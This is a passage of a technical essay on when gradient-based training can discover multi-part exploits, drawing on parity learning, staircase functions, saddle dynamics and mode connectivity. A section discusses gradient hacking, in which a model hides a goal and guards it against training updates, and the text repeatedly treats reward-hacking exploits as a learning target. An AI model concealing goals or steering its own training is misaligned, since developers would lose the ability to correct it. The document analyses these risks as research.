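Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the same pattern for networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices. The point where all the weights are zero is a saddle, meaning that the gradient is zero there but some directions lead to lower loss. The time to leave it grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ for two layers and as $\varepsilon^{-(L-2)}$ for $L > 2$ layers. Two-layer networks leave faster because the loss around zero curves downward in some directions, so a small displacement grows exponentially. Deeper networks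 lack this curvature at zero, so the loss is much flatter there.

### Larger starting weights and noise

The wait depends so strongly on the starting values that a coordinated change can be easy in one network and practically impossible in another. Starting five weights at 0.1 instead of 0.01 shortens the wait a thousandfold. Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks with large enough initial weights start close to a solution and far from any saddle, and the plateaus disappeared in their experiments with such networks.

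Gradient descent can also take a long time when the weights start at ordinary random values rather than small ones. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018), the number of steps from such a start grows exponentially with the number of weights. Random weights with a variance of 1 have an average size below 1, so a product of many of them is usually tiny. Shamir notes that added noise, adaptive step sizes or a different starting scheme might avoid the problem, and that plain gradient descent often works well on deep linear networks in practice.

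For exploits, the number of parts missing at the start matters most. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks in which only the first $r$ layers start with small weights and the rest start at normal size. How the waiting time grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks depends only on $r$, whatever the total number of layers. With one small layer it doesn't grow, with two it grows logarithmically, and with three or more it grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$. Rawal and DeWeese proved this for a broad class of nonlinear networks. When they fitted one constant for each $r$ from 1 to 6, the formula closely predicted waiting times at starting scales they had not used for the fit. The theorem requires the correct output to have some linear correlation with the input, which gives the network a signal to follow at the start.

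In the five-weight example, if training has already brought three weights near 1 for another purpose, the wait falls from about 170,000 units to about 2. An exploit that needs five abilities may therefore be easy to reach for a model that already has three of them. Digital organisms had the same advantage when simpler functions had already supplied parts of EQU.

If there are two or more weights and all are exactly zero, gradient descent doesn't change them. SGD's random sampling of data doesn't help in this example, because the gradient for every data point contains the same product of the other weights and is also zero. The noise has to come from elsewhere, such as random changes that engineers add to the weights or updates that serve other tasks. If each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight, the weights will typically be about 0.1 in size after 10,000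 steps. Five weights of that size need only about 170 more units of time, provided their product is positive. If the product is negative, gradient descent pushes the weights back toward zero until noise changes the sign of one of them.

Adaptive optimizers, which developers commonly use to train language models, can shorten the wait too. They divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. In the noiseless five-weight example, an adaptive optimizer called Adam would need under a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The speedup is less certain in real training, because sampling noise can be far larger than such a small gradient, and dividing by the size of the noise doesn't make the gradient easier to follow.

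### A circuit that needs several parts

Language models learn at least one useful mechanism of this kind, the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input, for example by recalling what followed the last occurrence of a word. The circuit needs a component in one layer that records which item came before each position, and another in a later layer that finds a match and copies the item that followed it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, presume that neither component lowers the loss on its own.

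They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a task that requires such a circuit. Each input showed two images with randomly chosen labels, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes, which the network had to label. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when the network had learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as the circuit formed.

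To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the circuit's computations at their ideal values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. When they supplied the first layer's entire contribution, the transition took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying step, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that the plateau and sudden drop result from the interaction of three parts, each of which the network can learn smoothly if the others are present. A model with three vectors whose product must match a target behaves the same way.

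This is good evidence that gradient descent can build a mechanism from parts that depend on one another. The networks were small and the task did not involve an exploit, but the calculation would be the same for an exploit with a similar structure. The parts may also have been somewhat useful from the start. Early in training, the first-layer components lowered the loss by themselves, perhaps by learning simpler patterns. This resembles how biological parts change function.

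### Would training build a structure that steers its own updates?

Much of the debate about matched and redundant parts concerned gradient hacking, the hypothesis that a model could deliberately influence how training changes it. In *Gradient hacking* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered a model that has a goal and conceals it during training. Such a model might check whether its goal is intact and perform very badly if it is not, though this failure would never have to occur. Hubinger argued that gradient descent calculates the effect of each weight with the others held fixed, so any change to the goal would lead to failure and training would leave the goal alone.

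The matching penalty above shows a weakness in this argument. A large change to one weight alone is very harmful under that penalty, but the gradient at the start doesn't reflect the penalty at all. Conjecture makes the more general objection that gradient descent optimizes every part separately and at the same time. If a structure makes the network perform worse, a single update will weaken the structure, its inputs, its connections to the output and the output's dependence on it. This applies to every part that affects the loss through a differentiable path.

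A two-variable example shows how training could weaken a check until it disappears. Suppose training favors raising a trait $x$, and a check of strength $c$ penalizes the change, so that the loss is $-x + cx^2$. For a given $c$, the trait settles at $1/(2c)$, where the benefit and the penalty balance. But the gradient for $c$ is $x^2$, which is positive whenever the trait has moved at all, so training also lowers $c$. The weaker check lets the trait move further, which weakens the check faster. A check with an initial strength of 10 disappears after about 1,300 units of time. A stronger check takes longer to disappear, and training might end first.

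*Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021) argues that a check with a sharp threshold does no better. The gradient keeps pointing toward the threshold until an update crosses it and the model fails. Training may then move back and forth across the threshold until something else changes, most likely the model's commitment to failing or its ability to notice the updates. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model would probably have almost perfect loss already, so it would only have to resist random drift, and a gradual penalty would be enough for that. The post answered that real tasks are too complex for perfect scores and that developers can keep making them harder. If the loss really were perfect, training would do little to remove the structure, but it also would not have favored building it.

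An exploit lowers the loss once it is complete, but a structure that only protects a goal need not lower it even then, which is the more serious difficulty. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) argues that a model's weights select a position on a loss landscape but cannot change its shape. With a fixed loss, a structure can last only if it sits at a local minimum or if training fails to converge. The post considers training unlikely to reach such a minimum, since it "can't rely on the gradient to form those subnetworks." But it also notes that developers often stop training large models before convergence, and Conjecture accepts that a harmful structure could persist for a whole training run in a very flat region.

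Redundancy might make survival easier, but training would first have to produce the redundant parts. A commenter on *Thoughts on gradient hacking* suggested that two parts might both develop because they do useful reasoning and only later serve another purpose. Another expected the rest of the network to rely on whichever part was slightly better. Singh and colleagues' results support the first commenter only in that networks keep redundant parts. Their network developed several induction heads although one was enough, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%. But all of these heads helped with the task that training rewarded.

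These objections are weaker in reinforcement learning, and Conjecture limits its argument to supervised training on data the model can't influence. A model that understood how reinforcement learning works could influence its updates by choosing what to attempt, without any special structure to protect its weights. Training would only have to teach it to reason about its situation, which can lower the loss for many other reasons.

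## Parity, a task with no partial credit

Learning theorists have a standard example of a task in which an incomplete solution earns no credit. Each input is a list of $n$ bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$ and set by independent fair coin flips. Someone secretly chooses $k$ of the $n$ positions, and the label of each input is the product of the bits at those positions. The label is $-1$ if an odd number of the chosen bits are $-1$, and $+1$ otherwise. This function is called a parity, or a sparse parity if $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The learner sees labeled inputs and must learn to predict the label.

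The parity task involves no exploit, but it has the property that is supposed to prevent gradient descent from finding some exploits. A solution with one part missing is no more accurate than a coin flip.

### Why a partial guess earns nothing

Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3, so that the label is $x_1x_2x_3$. A learner has found two of them and predicts $x_1x_2$. The correlation between prediction and label is the average of their product. Since each bit squared is 1, that product is

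$$x_1x_2 \cdot x_1x_2x_3 = x_3,$$

which is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time. The correlation is zero, and the prediction is right on exactly half of the inputs.

The same happens with any wrong guess. If $\chi_S$ is the parity of the bits in a set $S$, then $\chi_T\chi_S$ is the product of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_T(x)\,\chi_S(x)] = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T = S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

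A guess with two correct positions out of three scores the same as a guess with none, so a learner who tests guesses one at a time can't tell which positions to keep. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions and 15,890,700 possible sets of six.

Twenty-five examples are almost always enough to identify the secret set. A wrong set matches each label with probability one half, so the chance that any of the 19,599 wrong sets of three matches all 25 labels is below 0.1%. A computer could check every set against those examples. If the labels contain no errors, it could also treat each example as an equation and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which is fast even when $k$ is large. Gradient descent instead follows an average over examples, and that average contains very little information about the secret positions.

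### How little of the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how little. Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and $h(x)$ the target function. With the loss $\tfrac12(p_w(x)-h(x))^2$, the gradient is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big].$$

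The first term is the same for every target. Only the second contains information about $h$, and it consists of correlations between $h$ and the entries of $\nabla p_w$. Since parities are uncorrelated with one another, they act like perpendicular directions, and the squared correlations of any one function with all of them add up to no more than that function's average square. If there are $|H|$ possible targets and $G^2$ bounds the average squared length of $\nabla p_w$, the variance of the gradient across targets is therefore at most

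$$\frac{G^2}{|H|}.$$

This holds for every architecture and at every setting of the weights. For three secret positions among 50, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most about 1/140 of $G$. For six positions, that limit is about 1/4,000. If the secret set can have any size, there are $2^n$ targets, and the limit for 30 bits is about 1/33,000.

In the accompanying experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one wide hidden layer to compute the parity of a random subset of the input bits, which could be any size. The task became harder as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance. They attributed the failure to uninformative gradients rather than local minima.

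A second experiment tested the effect of partial credit. Each input was a group of $k$ small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the product of the $k$ slopes. Networks trained only on that label learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also rewarded the correct slope for each image, networks learned the task for groups of up to four within 2,500 steps. Training a model to write down intermediate results can help in the same way.

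In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, a learner never sees individual examples. It queries the average of some quantity over the data and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Kearns proved that any learner limited to such queries needs exponentially many of them to learn parities, as Feldman (2010) recounts in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*.

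The same sum of squares explains why. No query can have a correlation above $\tau$ with more than $1/\tau^2$ parities, so an uninformative answer rules out at most that many. With six secret positions among 50 and a tolerance of 0.1, each query may eliminate only 100 candidates, and the learner may need about 160,000 queries. A tolerance of 0.01 reduces this to about 1,600 queries, but estimating an average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, compared with 100 for 0.1. If the learner uses fresh examples for every query, it needs about 16 million examples at either tolerance, or about one per candidate.

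### Networks learn sparse parities anyway

Training on sixteen million examples is feasible, though that is a lot for such a simple rule. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training learns sparse parities in a number of steps close to the statistical query limit. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions, 15 network configurations, several kinds of random starting weights and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$.

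Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation that noise moves the weights around until they happen to land on the solution. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Training time depended heavily on the starting weights but varied little when only the random sample of data changed. Widening the network would let a random search test more possibilities at once, but it stopped helping beyond a certain width.

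Training succeeds because a network's output is not a guess at a single set. It is a mixture of many functions, and the mixture can have a tiny correlation with the right parity. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with one neuron that outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the product of output and label. The gradient for weight $i$ is then

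$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\big(\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\big)\Big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if at least half of the bits are $+1$ and 0 otherwise. If position $i$ is in the secret set, $x_i$ cancels one of the bits in the label and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If it isn't, the product has $k+1$ bits. A majority vote among all the bits is slightly correlated with products of a few bits, and the correlation shrinks as the products get longer. For even $k$, the secret positions therefore have larger gradients than the others.

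With 51 bits and four secret positions, the gradient has magnitude about 0.00115 for each of the four relevant weights and about 0.00007 for each of the other 47, so the relevant weights start to move about 16 times as fast. Sampling noise makes this difference hard to detect, since it takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the noise in each gradient entry to 0.00115. With $n$ bits and $k$ secret positions, the gradient for the relevant weights shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so finding the secret positions this way takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples.

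Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn the task from this signal, but the proof requires special starting weights and batches large enough for the right positions to stand out after a single step. The proof does not cover the runs that succeeded with one example per step. Their experiments covered only small cases, and the exponent got worse as $n$ increased.

While the signal accumulates, the loss and accuracy stay almost flat, but the network is changing. The largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value rises steadily long before the accuracy does, and it behaves differently when the labels are pure noise. Barak and colleagues call such quantities hidden progress measures. They also analyzed an idealized network that multiplies $k$ sums and behaves much like the earlier product-of-weights example. With three or more secret positions and many bits,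 this network's error stays at 49% or above for nearly all of training.

A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that training isn't approaching an exploit. To get a warning, developers would have to measure something inside the model. The researchers knew what to look for in the parity task because they had designed it.

The length of the plateau also depends on the network. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that a network can represent a known parity with a few neurons but may need many more to discover it. In their idealized model, the number of examples behind each gradient multiplied by the number of distinct features has to reach roughly $n^{k-1}$, where copies of the same neuron do not count as distinct. A network with ten times as many distinct features therefore needs about a tenth as many examples per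 gradient.

### Staircases and the largest leap

A small change to the target can remove most of the difficulty. Compare two functions of the same three bits:

$$f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

A network that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on $f$ and 3 on $g$. On $g$, learning to predict $x_1$ lowers the error to 2, adding $x_1x_2$ lowers it to 1, and adding the last term lowers it to 0. Learning theorists call $g$ a staircase. On $f$, predicting $x_1$ or $x_1x_2$ raises the error from 1 to 2. The only term that helps is the complete product, and it helps even with a small coefficient. For example, predicting $0.01\,x_1x_2x_3$ lowers the error to about 0.98.

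Learning each term of the staircase also makes the next one easier to find. The gradient for a neuron's weight on $x_2$ is the correlation between the target and the product of $x_2$ and the neuron's sensitivity to its input. At first that sensitivity barely depends on $x_1$, so the gradient contains almost no signal from the term $x_1x_2$, which is uncorrelated with $x_2$ alone. Once the neuron responds strongly to $x_1$, its sensitivity depends on $x_1$ too, so the product includes $x_1x_2$ and the gradient contains a signal from that term.

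Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this idea into a measure called leap complexity. To calculate it, write the target as a sum of products and put the products in some order. Each product adds some number of bits that no earlier product contained, and the largest such number is the leap for that order. The leap of the function is the smallest value that any order achieves. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for a target that depends on a fixed number of bits, the number of training steps grows as

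$$n^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\;1)},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Growth in training steps | Value for $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $n^2$ | 10,000 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | $n$ | 100 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $n$ | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | $n^5$ | 10 billion |
| $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | $n^2$ | 10,000 |

The values in the last column leave out the constants, so they only show how the targets compare. The total number of bits matters much less than the largest number of bits the network has to find at once. Adding one intermediate term halfway to a six-bit product reduces the exponent from 5 to 2. The staircase doesn't need every step, since dropping the middle term of the three-bit staircase leaves the exponent at 1. Similarly, the digital organisms still evolved EQU when one or two of the simpler functions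 earned no reward.

In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a 300-neuron network on inputs of $n = 100$ bits. The target was the sum of four terms: $x_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The network learned $x_1$ in roughly $n$ steps, each of the next two terms in about $n^3$ steps, and the last in about $n^4$.

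The staircase is the closest formal counterpart to a gradually improving path. It suggests that the difficulty of learning an exploit depends on how many new parts a model has to find between one rewarded stage and the next. An exploit with 14 parts could be easy to learn if nearly every part adds some reward, while one with six could be practically out of reach if the model is rewarded only for finding all six. Only the parts the model still lacks count, as in the product-of-weights example.

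### Which functions can evolve

In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant asked which functions natural selection can produce in a realistic time. In this model, an organism's circuit computes some function of its circumstances, and its performance is the correlation between that function and an ideal one. Each generation tests a limited number of mutations on a limited number of experiences. If some mutations improve performance by a noticeable amount, selection picks one of them. Otherwise it picks one that makes little difference. A class of functions is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process gets close to any ideal function in the class with a population and number of generations that grow only polynomially.

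Valiant proved that parities of arbitrary sets of bits are not evolvable when the inputs are uniformly random. But rules of the form "these bits are all $+1$" are. Both kinds of function need every one of their bits, and the difference lies in what an incomplete version earns:

| Bits the organism's rule uses | Error if the ideal is "bits 1, 2 and 3 are all $+1$" | Error if the ideal is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 |
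|---|---|---|
| None (always answers $+1$) | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column the organism combines its bits with "and", and in the last column it multiplies them. If the function of the "and" rule were to detect exactly when all three bits are $+1$, the rule would meet Behe's original definition of irreducible complexity, yet each added bit improves it. Valiant notes that an organism that always answers $+1$ can even reduce its error from 7/8 to 1/2 by checking bit 4, which is irrelevant. It can drop that bit later, just as the builders of the stone bridge removed the middle stone.

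Gradient descent and evolution face closely related limits in learning parity. Feldman proved that evolvability in Valiant's original sense is equivalent to learning from correlational queries, a restricted kind of statistical query that returns only the correlation between the target and a function the learner chooses. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extended the equivalence to targets that change slowly. The part of the squared-loss gradient that depends on the target is made up of these correlations. A method that follows this gradient with limited precision therefore has the same trouble with parity as a population that can test only a limited number of mutations.

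Feldman's 2010 paper also shows when an improving path must exist. Suppose the current rule is $\psi$, the target is $f$, and some function $g$ with an average square of at most 1 has a correlation of at least $\gamma$ with the remaining error $f - \psi$. Adding a little of $g$ to the rule then gives

$$\|f - \psi - \gamma g\|^2 \;\le\; \|f-\psi\|^2 - 2\gamma^2 + \gamma^2 \;=\; \|f-\psi\|^2 - \gamma^2,$$

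so the squared error falls by at least $\gamma^2$. Feldman proved that if statistical queries can learn a class of functions on a known distribution, a small set of candidates for $g$ always contains one that works. Every such class can therefore evolve without any loss of performance along the way, provided that performance means squared error and the rule can give graded answers.

This applies even to sparse parities with a small, fixed $k$. With three secret positions among 50, the candidates could be the 19,600 possible products. Adding a small amount of the correct one immediately lowers the error, so any learner that can test them all has an improving path. This resembles the policy that exploits in 1% of attempts and gains by doing so more often. But in Feldman's proof the designer can choose candidates to suit the class, while a network can move only in the directions its own weights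 allow.

Valiant thought that evolution produces complex organs in stages, each with a target that the environment and the results of earlier stages had made evolvable. Staircases are similar, except that one target contains all the stages.

### Where the theorems apply

These results rest on assumptions that real training may not meet. One is that the bits are fair and independent, which makes the correlations zero. If each bit is instead $+1$ with probability 0.75, the covariance between the label $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1$ is about 0.19, while the covariance with a bit outside the secret set is still zero. Simple averages can then identify the secret positions one at a time. Real data rarely resembles fair coin flips, so it may happen to contain some of the signal that parity lacks.

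The order of the data matters too. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, studied inputs that form a random walk, in which each input differs from the one before by at most one bit. The label changes exactly when a secret bit flips. With three secret positions among 50, it takes about 92 flips on average for all three to flip at least once. Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn from these flips if the loss compares changes in its output with changes in the label. For any fixed $k$, the number of examples it needs grows only about linearly with $n$. The result also covers other functions of a few bits, as long as each of those bits affects the label enough.

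They also proved that gradient descent with noise, large batches and a standard loss gains almost nothing from the random walk, although small batches sometimes seemed to help in their experiments. So the same target can be easy or hard to learn depending on the order of the examples, the loss and the batch size. The same may be true of exploits. A training process that compares nearly identical attempts could detect which details affect the reward even if no detail is useful by itself.

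The conjecture of Abbe and colleagues also assumes that a network starts with random weights that favor no direction in the input. They proved a version of it only for some functions of normally distributed inputs, and only for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the weights. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still describes the lower bound for standard networks as a conjecture proved only under specific assumptions. A language model already trained on vast amounts of text starts with very different weights, and none of these theorems estimates how large a leap a given exploit would be for it.

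Statistical queries are also an imperfect model of actual SGD, as Barzilai and Shamir (2026) explain in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. The query model allows worst-case errors in the answers, while the noise in SGD comes from random sampling. The model can therefore overestimate how hard a problem is for SGD. If the label equals one unknown bit out of $n$, SGD on a suitable network finds the bit in about $\log n$ steps, whereas the query model predicts complexity that grows as a power of $n$. Earlier researchers designed an artificial network on which SGD learns parities of any size, because training it amounts to Gaussian elimination.

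Barzilai and Shamir proved lower bounds for plain SGD, without the artificial noise. They consider a loss that is nearly flat until the weights line up with the directions that matter. While the loss is flat, sampling noise dominates the updates, so the weights move much like a random walk, which rarely lines up with any particular direction in a high-dimensional space. For a product of $p$ smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each depending on a different unknown direction, SGD needs on the order of $n^{p-1}$ steps, which matches the scaling for sparse parity.

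They also studied a wave-like function, a continuous version of parity. For large enough $n$, two-layer networks make almost no progress on it for at least $e^{n^{1/3}}$ steps. This bound is only about 22,000 steps for $n = 1{,}000$, but about $10^{43}$ for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

The conditions for these bounds include normally distributed inputs, random starting weights, a small learning rate and a fresh example at every step. Barzilai and Shamir note that small changes to the procedure, such as reusing a batch or transforming the labels first, can beat the bound of $n^{p-1}$ for some targets.

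## Whether large networks have barriers in their loss at all

A plateau like the one in the parity task slows training, but a barrier would stop it, because every route to the exploit would first raise the loss. Some people doubt that large networks have barriers. They argue that with billions of weights to change, some direction almost always lowers the loss, so training can go around any obstacle. People also make this argument in the debate about scheming.

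### Minima and saddle points

Gradient descent stops at a critical point, where the gradient is exactly zero. What kind of point it is depends on how the loss curves. Near a critical point $w^*$, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12 \sum_i \lambda_i v_i^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are distances moved along a set of perpendicular directions and each $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in one of them. If all the curvatures are positive, every small change raises the loss and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, and there is a way down.

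Suppose each curvature at a critical point were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. With 20 weights, about one critical point in a million would be a minimum. With a billion weights, the chance of a minimum would have about 300 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

Real curvatures are not independent like coin flips, but results on random landscapes, reviewed in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), support the same conclusion. In such landscapes, critical points with a high loss are almost always saddles, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues also searched for critical points in a small network trained on shrunken images and found, as the theory predicted, that those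 with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions.

Many of the measured curvatures were close to zero, so the critical points lay on plateaus. Near a saddle, each update multiplies the displacement $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, which is greater than 1 if the curvature $\lambda_i$ is negative. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, a displacement of one millionth grows to 1 in about 145 steps if the curvature is $-1$, and in about 138,000 steps if it is $-0.001$.

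Even if the loss has a downhill path, training may not reach an exploit, because the path may lead somewhere else. Someone also designed the grader, so the reward isn't a random function. The toy reward $3ab - a - b$ has a barrier between the start and the complete exploit, and adding a billion weights that don't affect this reward would leave the barrier unchanged. Extra weights help training reach the exploit only if they give the network another way to build it.

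### What the theorems guarantee

Theorists have proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in very wide networks. The proofs typically assume squared error, random starting weights, training inputs that differ sufficiently from one another, and far more neurons than training examples. Each weight then needs to move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model, whose squared error has no bad local minima.

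If the only way to reach zero loss is to memorize wrong labels, such a network will memorize them. But when several solutions have zero loss, the guarantee doesn't determine which one training reaches. It also covers only fixed training data, so it doesn't apply to an exploit that a model must first produce during reinforcement learning.

Other theorems concern whether the weight settings with a loss below some level form one connected region. If they do, no solution in that region lies behind a barrier higher than that level. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of methods for combining networks, describes early work by Freeman and Bruna that found no isolated bad valleys in the cases they studied, but notes that this is not a general theorem about deep networks.

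Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, proved a newer result for two-layer networks that can fit their training data exactly and whose neurons output zero when their input is negative. The theorem covers zero-loss solutions whose weights stay within a size limit that depends on the optimizer. For the Muon optimizer, these solutions form one connected set if the network has at least $4P$ neurons, where $P$ is the number of ways a neuron can split the training inputs into those that activate it and those that do not. With 100 examples of ten numbers each, $P$ can be about 3.8 trillion, so the theorem may require about 15 trillion neurons. Narrower networks might also have connected solutions, but the theorem does not cover them.

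Small networks can have barriers in their loss. Zhang and colleagues constructed a task for a two-neuron network on which Muon and AdamW, a more common optimizer, reach solutions in separate regions. The loss is zero in both regions, but any continuous path between them passes through a point where the loss is at least one half.

Training can also end in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies networks of 6 to 20 neurons trained to imitate another network of the same size. It gives a computer-assisted proof that such minima exist, and in its experiments training often ended in one. This became more likely as both networks grew, but such minima were much rarer when the learner had slightly more neurons than it needed.

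Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many bad local minima for almost all practical datasets. So the claim that large networks have no bad minima is false if taken literally. However, spare neurons seem to make training less likely to end in one. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) finds that large networks generally have lower barriers than small ones.

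### Joining two solutions by a curve

In 2018, two groups independently discovered that low-loss paths connect separately trained networks, a property now called mode connectivity. One group published *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, and Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues published *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. Garipov's group trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and first tested the straight line between each pair. For one type of network, the error rate rose to 90% halfway along the line, no better than guessing among the ten classes. For two others it reached 80% and 66%.

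Garipov and colleagues then tried a path with one bend. They fixed the two trained networks as endpoints and started the bend midway between them. At each step they picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. After this training, the loss and the error rate were nearly constant along the whole path. Such paths are not unique, since two runs with the same endpoints, 50 units apart, produced bends 29.6 units apart.

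Researchers in this field usually define a loss barrier as the rise along the straight line. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the standard formula:

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1} L\big((1-t)\,w_A + t\,w_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(w_A) + L(w_B)\big).$$

A barrier on the straight line need not be a barrier in the stricter sense, which requires every route to cross it.

Two networks can have a barrier on the straight line between them even if they compute the same function. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of $x$ by adding the outputs of two neurons, one with weight 1 and the other with weight $-1$. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by its weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the function, but halfway between the original network and the swapped one, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Researchers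 therefore often reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before they measure the barrier. According to Kiss and colleagues, the barrier stayed large after reordering in networks of ordinary width and became small only in much wider ones.

The existence of a low-loss path doesn't mean that gradient descent would follow it. Suppose the toy exploit has a third weight, $c$, which can remove the penalty for an incomplete exploit:

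$$R = ab - (1-c)(a + b - 2ab).$$

With $c = 0$, this reward is the earlier $3ab - a - b$, which has a barrier, and with $c = 1$ it is $ab$, which has none. If all three weights start at zero, raising $c$ to 1 and then raising $a$ and $b$ together reaches the exploit without ever lowering the reward.

Gradient descent doesn't take this route. At the start, the reward has a slope of $-1$ in both $a$ and $b$, which keeps them at zero, and no slope in $c$. Raising $c$ increases the reward only when $a$ or $b$ is above zero, and training pushes both back down. If noise raised $c$ to 0.9, the barrier would shrink from a third to less than 0.01, but the gradient doesn't push $c$ in that direction.

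The paths that Garipov and colleagues found have the same limitation. The loss is almost constant along them, so there is almost no gradient to move training from one end to the other. The researchers could find the paths only because they already had both endpoints. In the case of an exploit, the far endpoint is a network that uses the exploit, which training has not yet found.

### Networks that solve a task by different cues

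The networks that Garipov and colleagues connected had learned the same task from the same data, and probably solved it in similar ways. An exploit, however, solves a task differently from an honest solution. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues tested networks that did solve a task differently, because they relied on different cues.

Researchers added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to small photographs of ten kinds of object, with the box's position depending on the kind. A network can label these images by recognizing the object or by locating the box. The researchers trained one network on images with boxes and another on images without them. The first network relied on the box, and its accuracy fell sharply when they moved the box at random, whereas the second ignored the box.

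Lubana and colleagues found curved paths between the two networks along which accuracy stayed high, but no such straight path, even after reordering the neurons. A curve that kept accuracy high on one version of the images failed on others, for example when the boxes were in random places. They conjecture that if two solutions have no low-loss straight path between them after reordering, they must solve the task in different ways. They proved this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

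They also tested whether further training would stop a network from relying on the box. They trained networks on images with boxes, then for 100 more passes on images without any. At small and medium learning rates, the networks still relied on the box when it was present, and a low-loss straight path still joined the old and new weights. At a large learning rate, the networks came to ignore the box, and there was a barrier on the straight line between the old and new weights. Even a small learning rate changed the mechanism in networks whose original images had all contained a correct box, because these networks had never learned to use the objects and had to start doing so.

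In another experiment, a network was first trained on 47,500 images, 60% of which had a box, and then on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows its accuracy afterward on four kinds of test image. In the last column, the answer the box indicates counts as correct, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Training on the 2,500 images | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box, random object |
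|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
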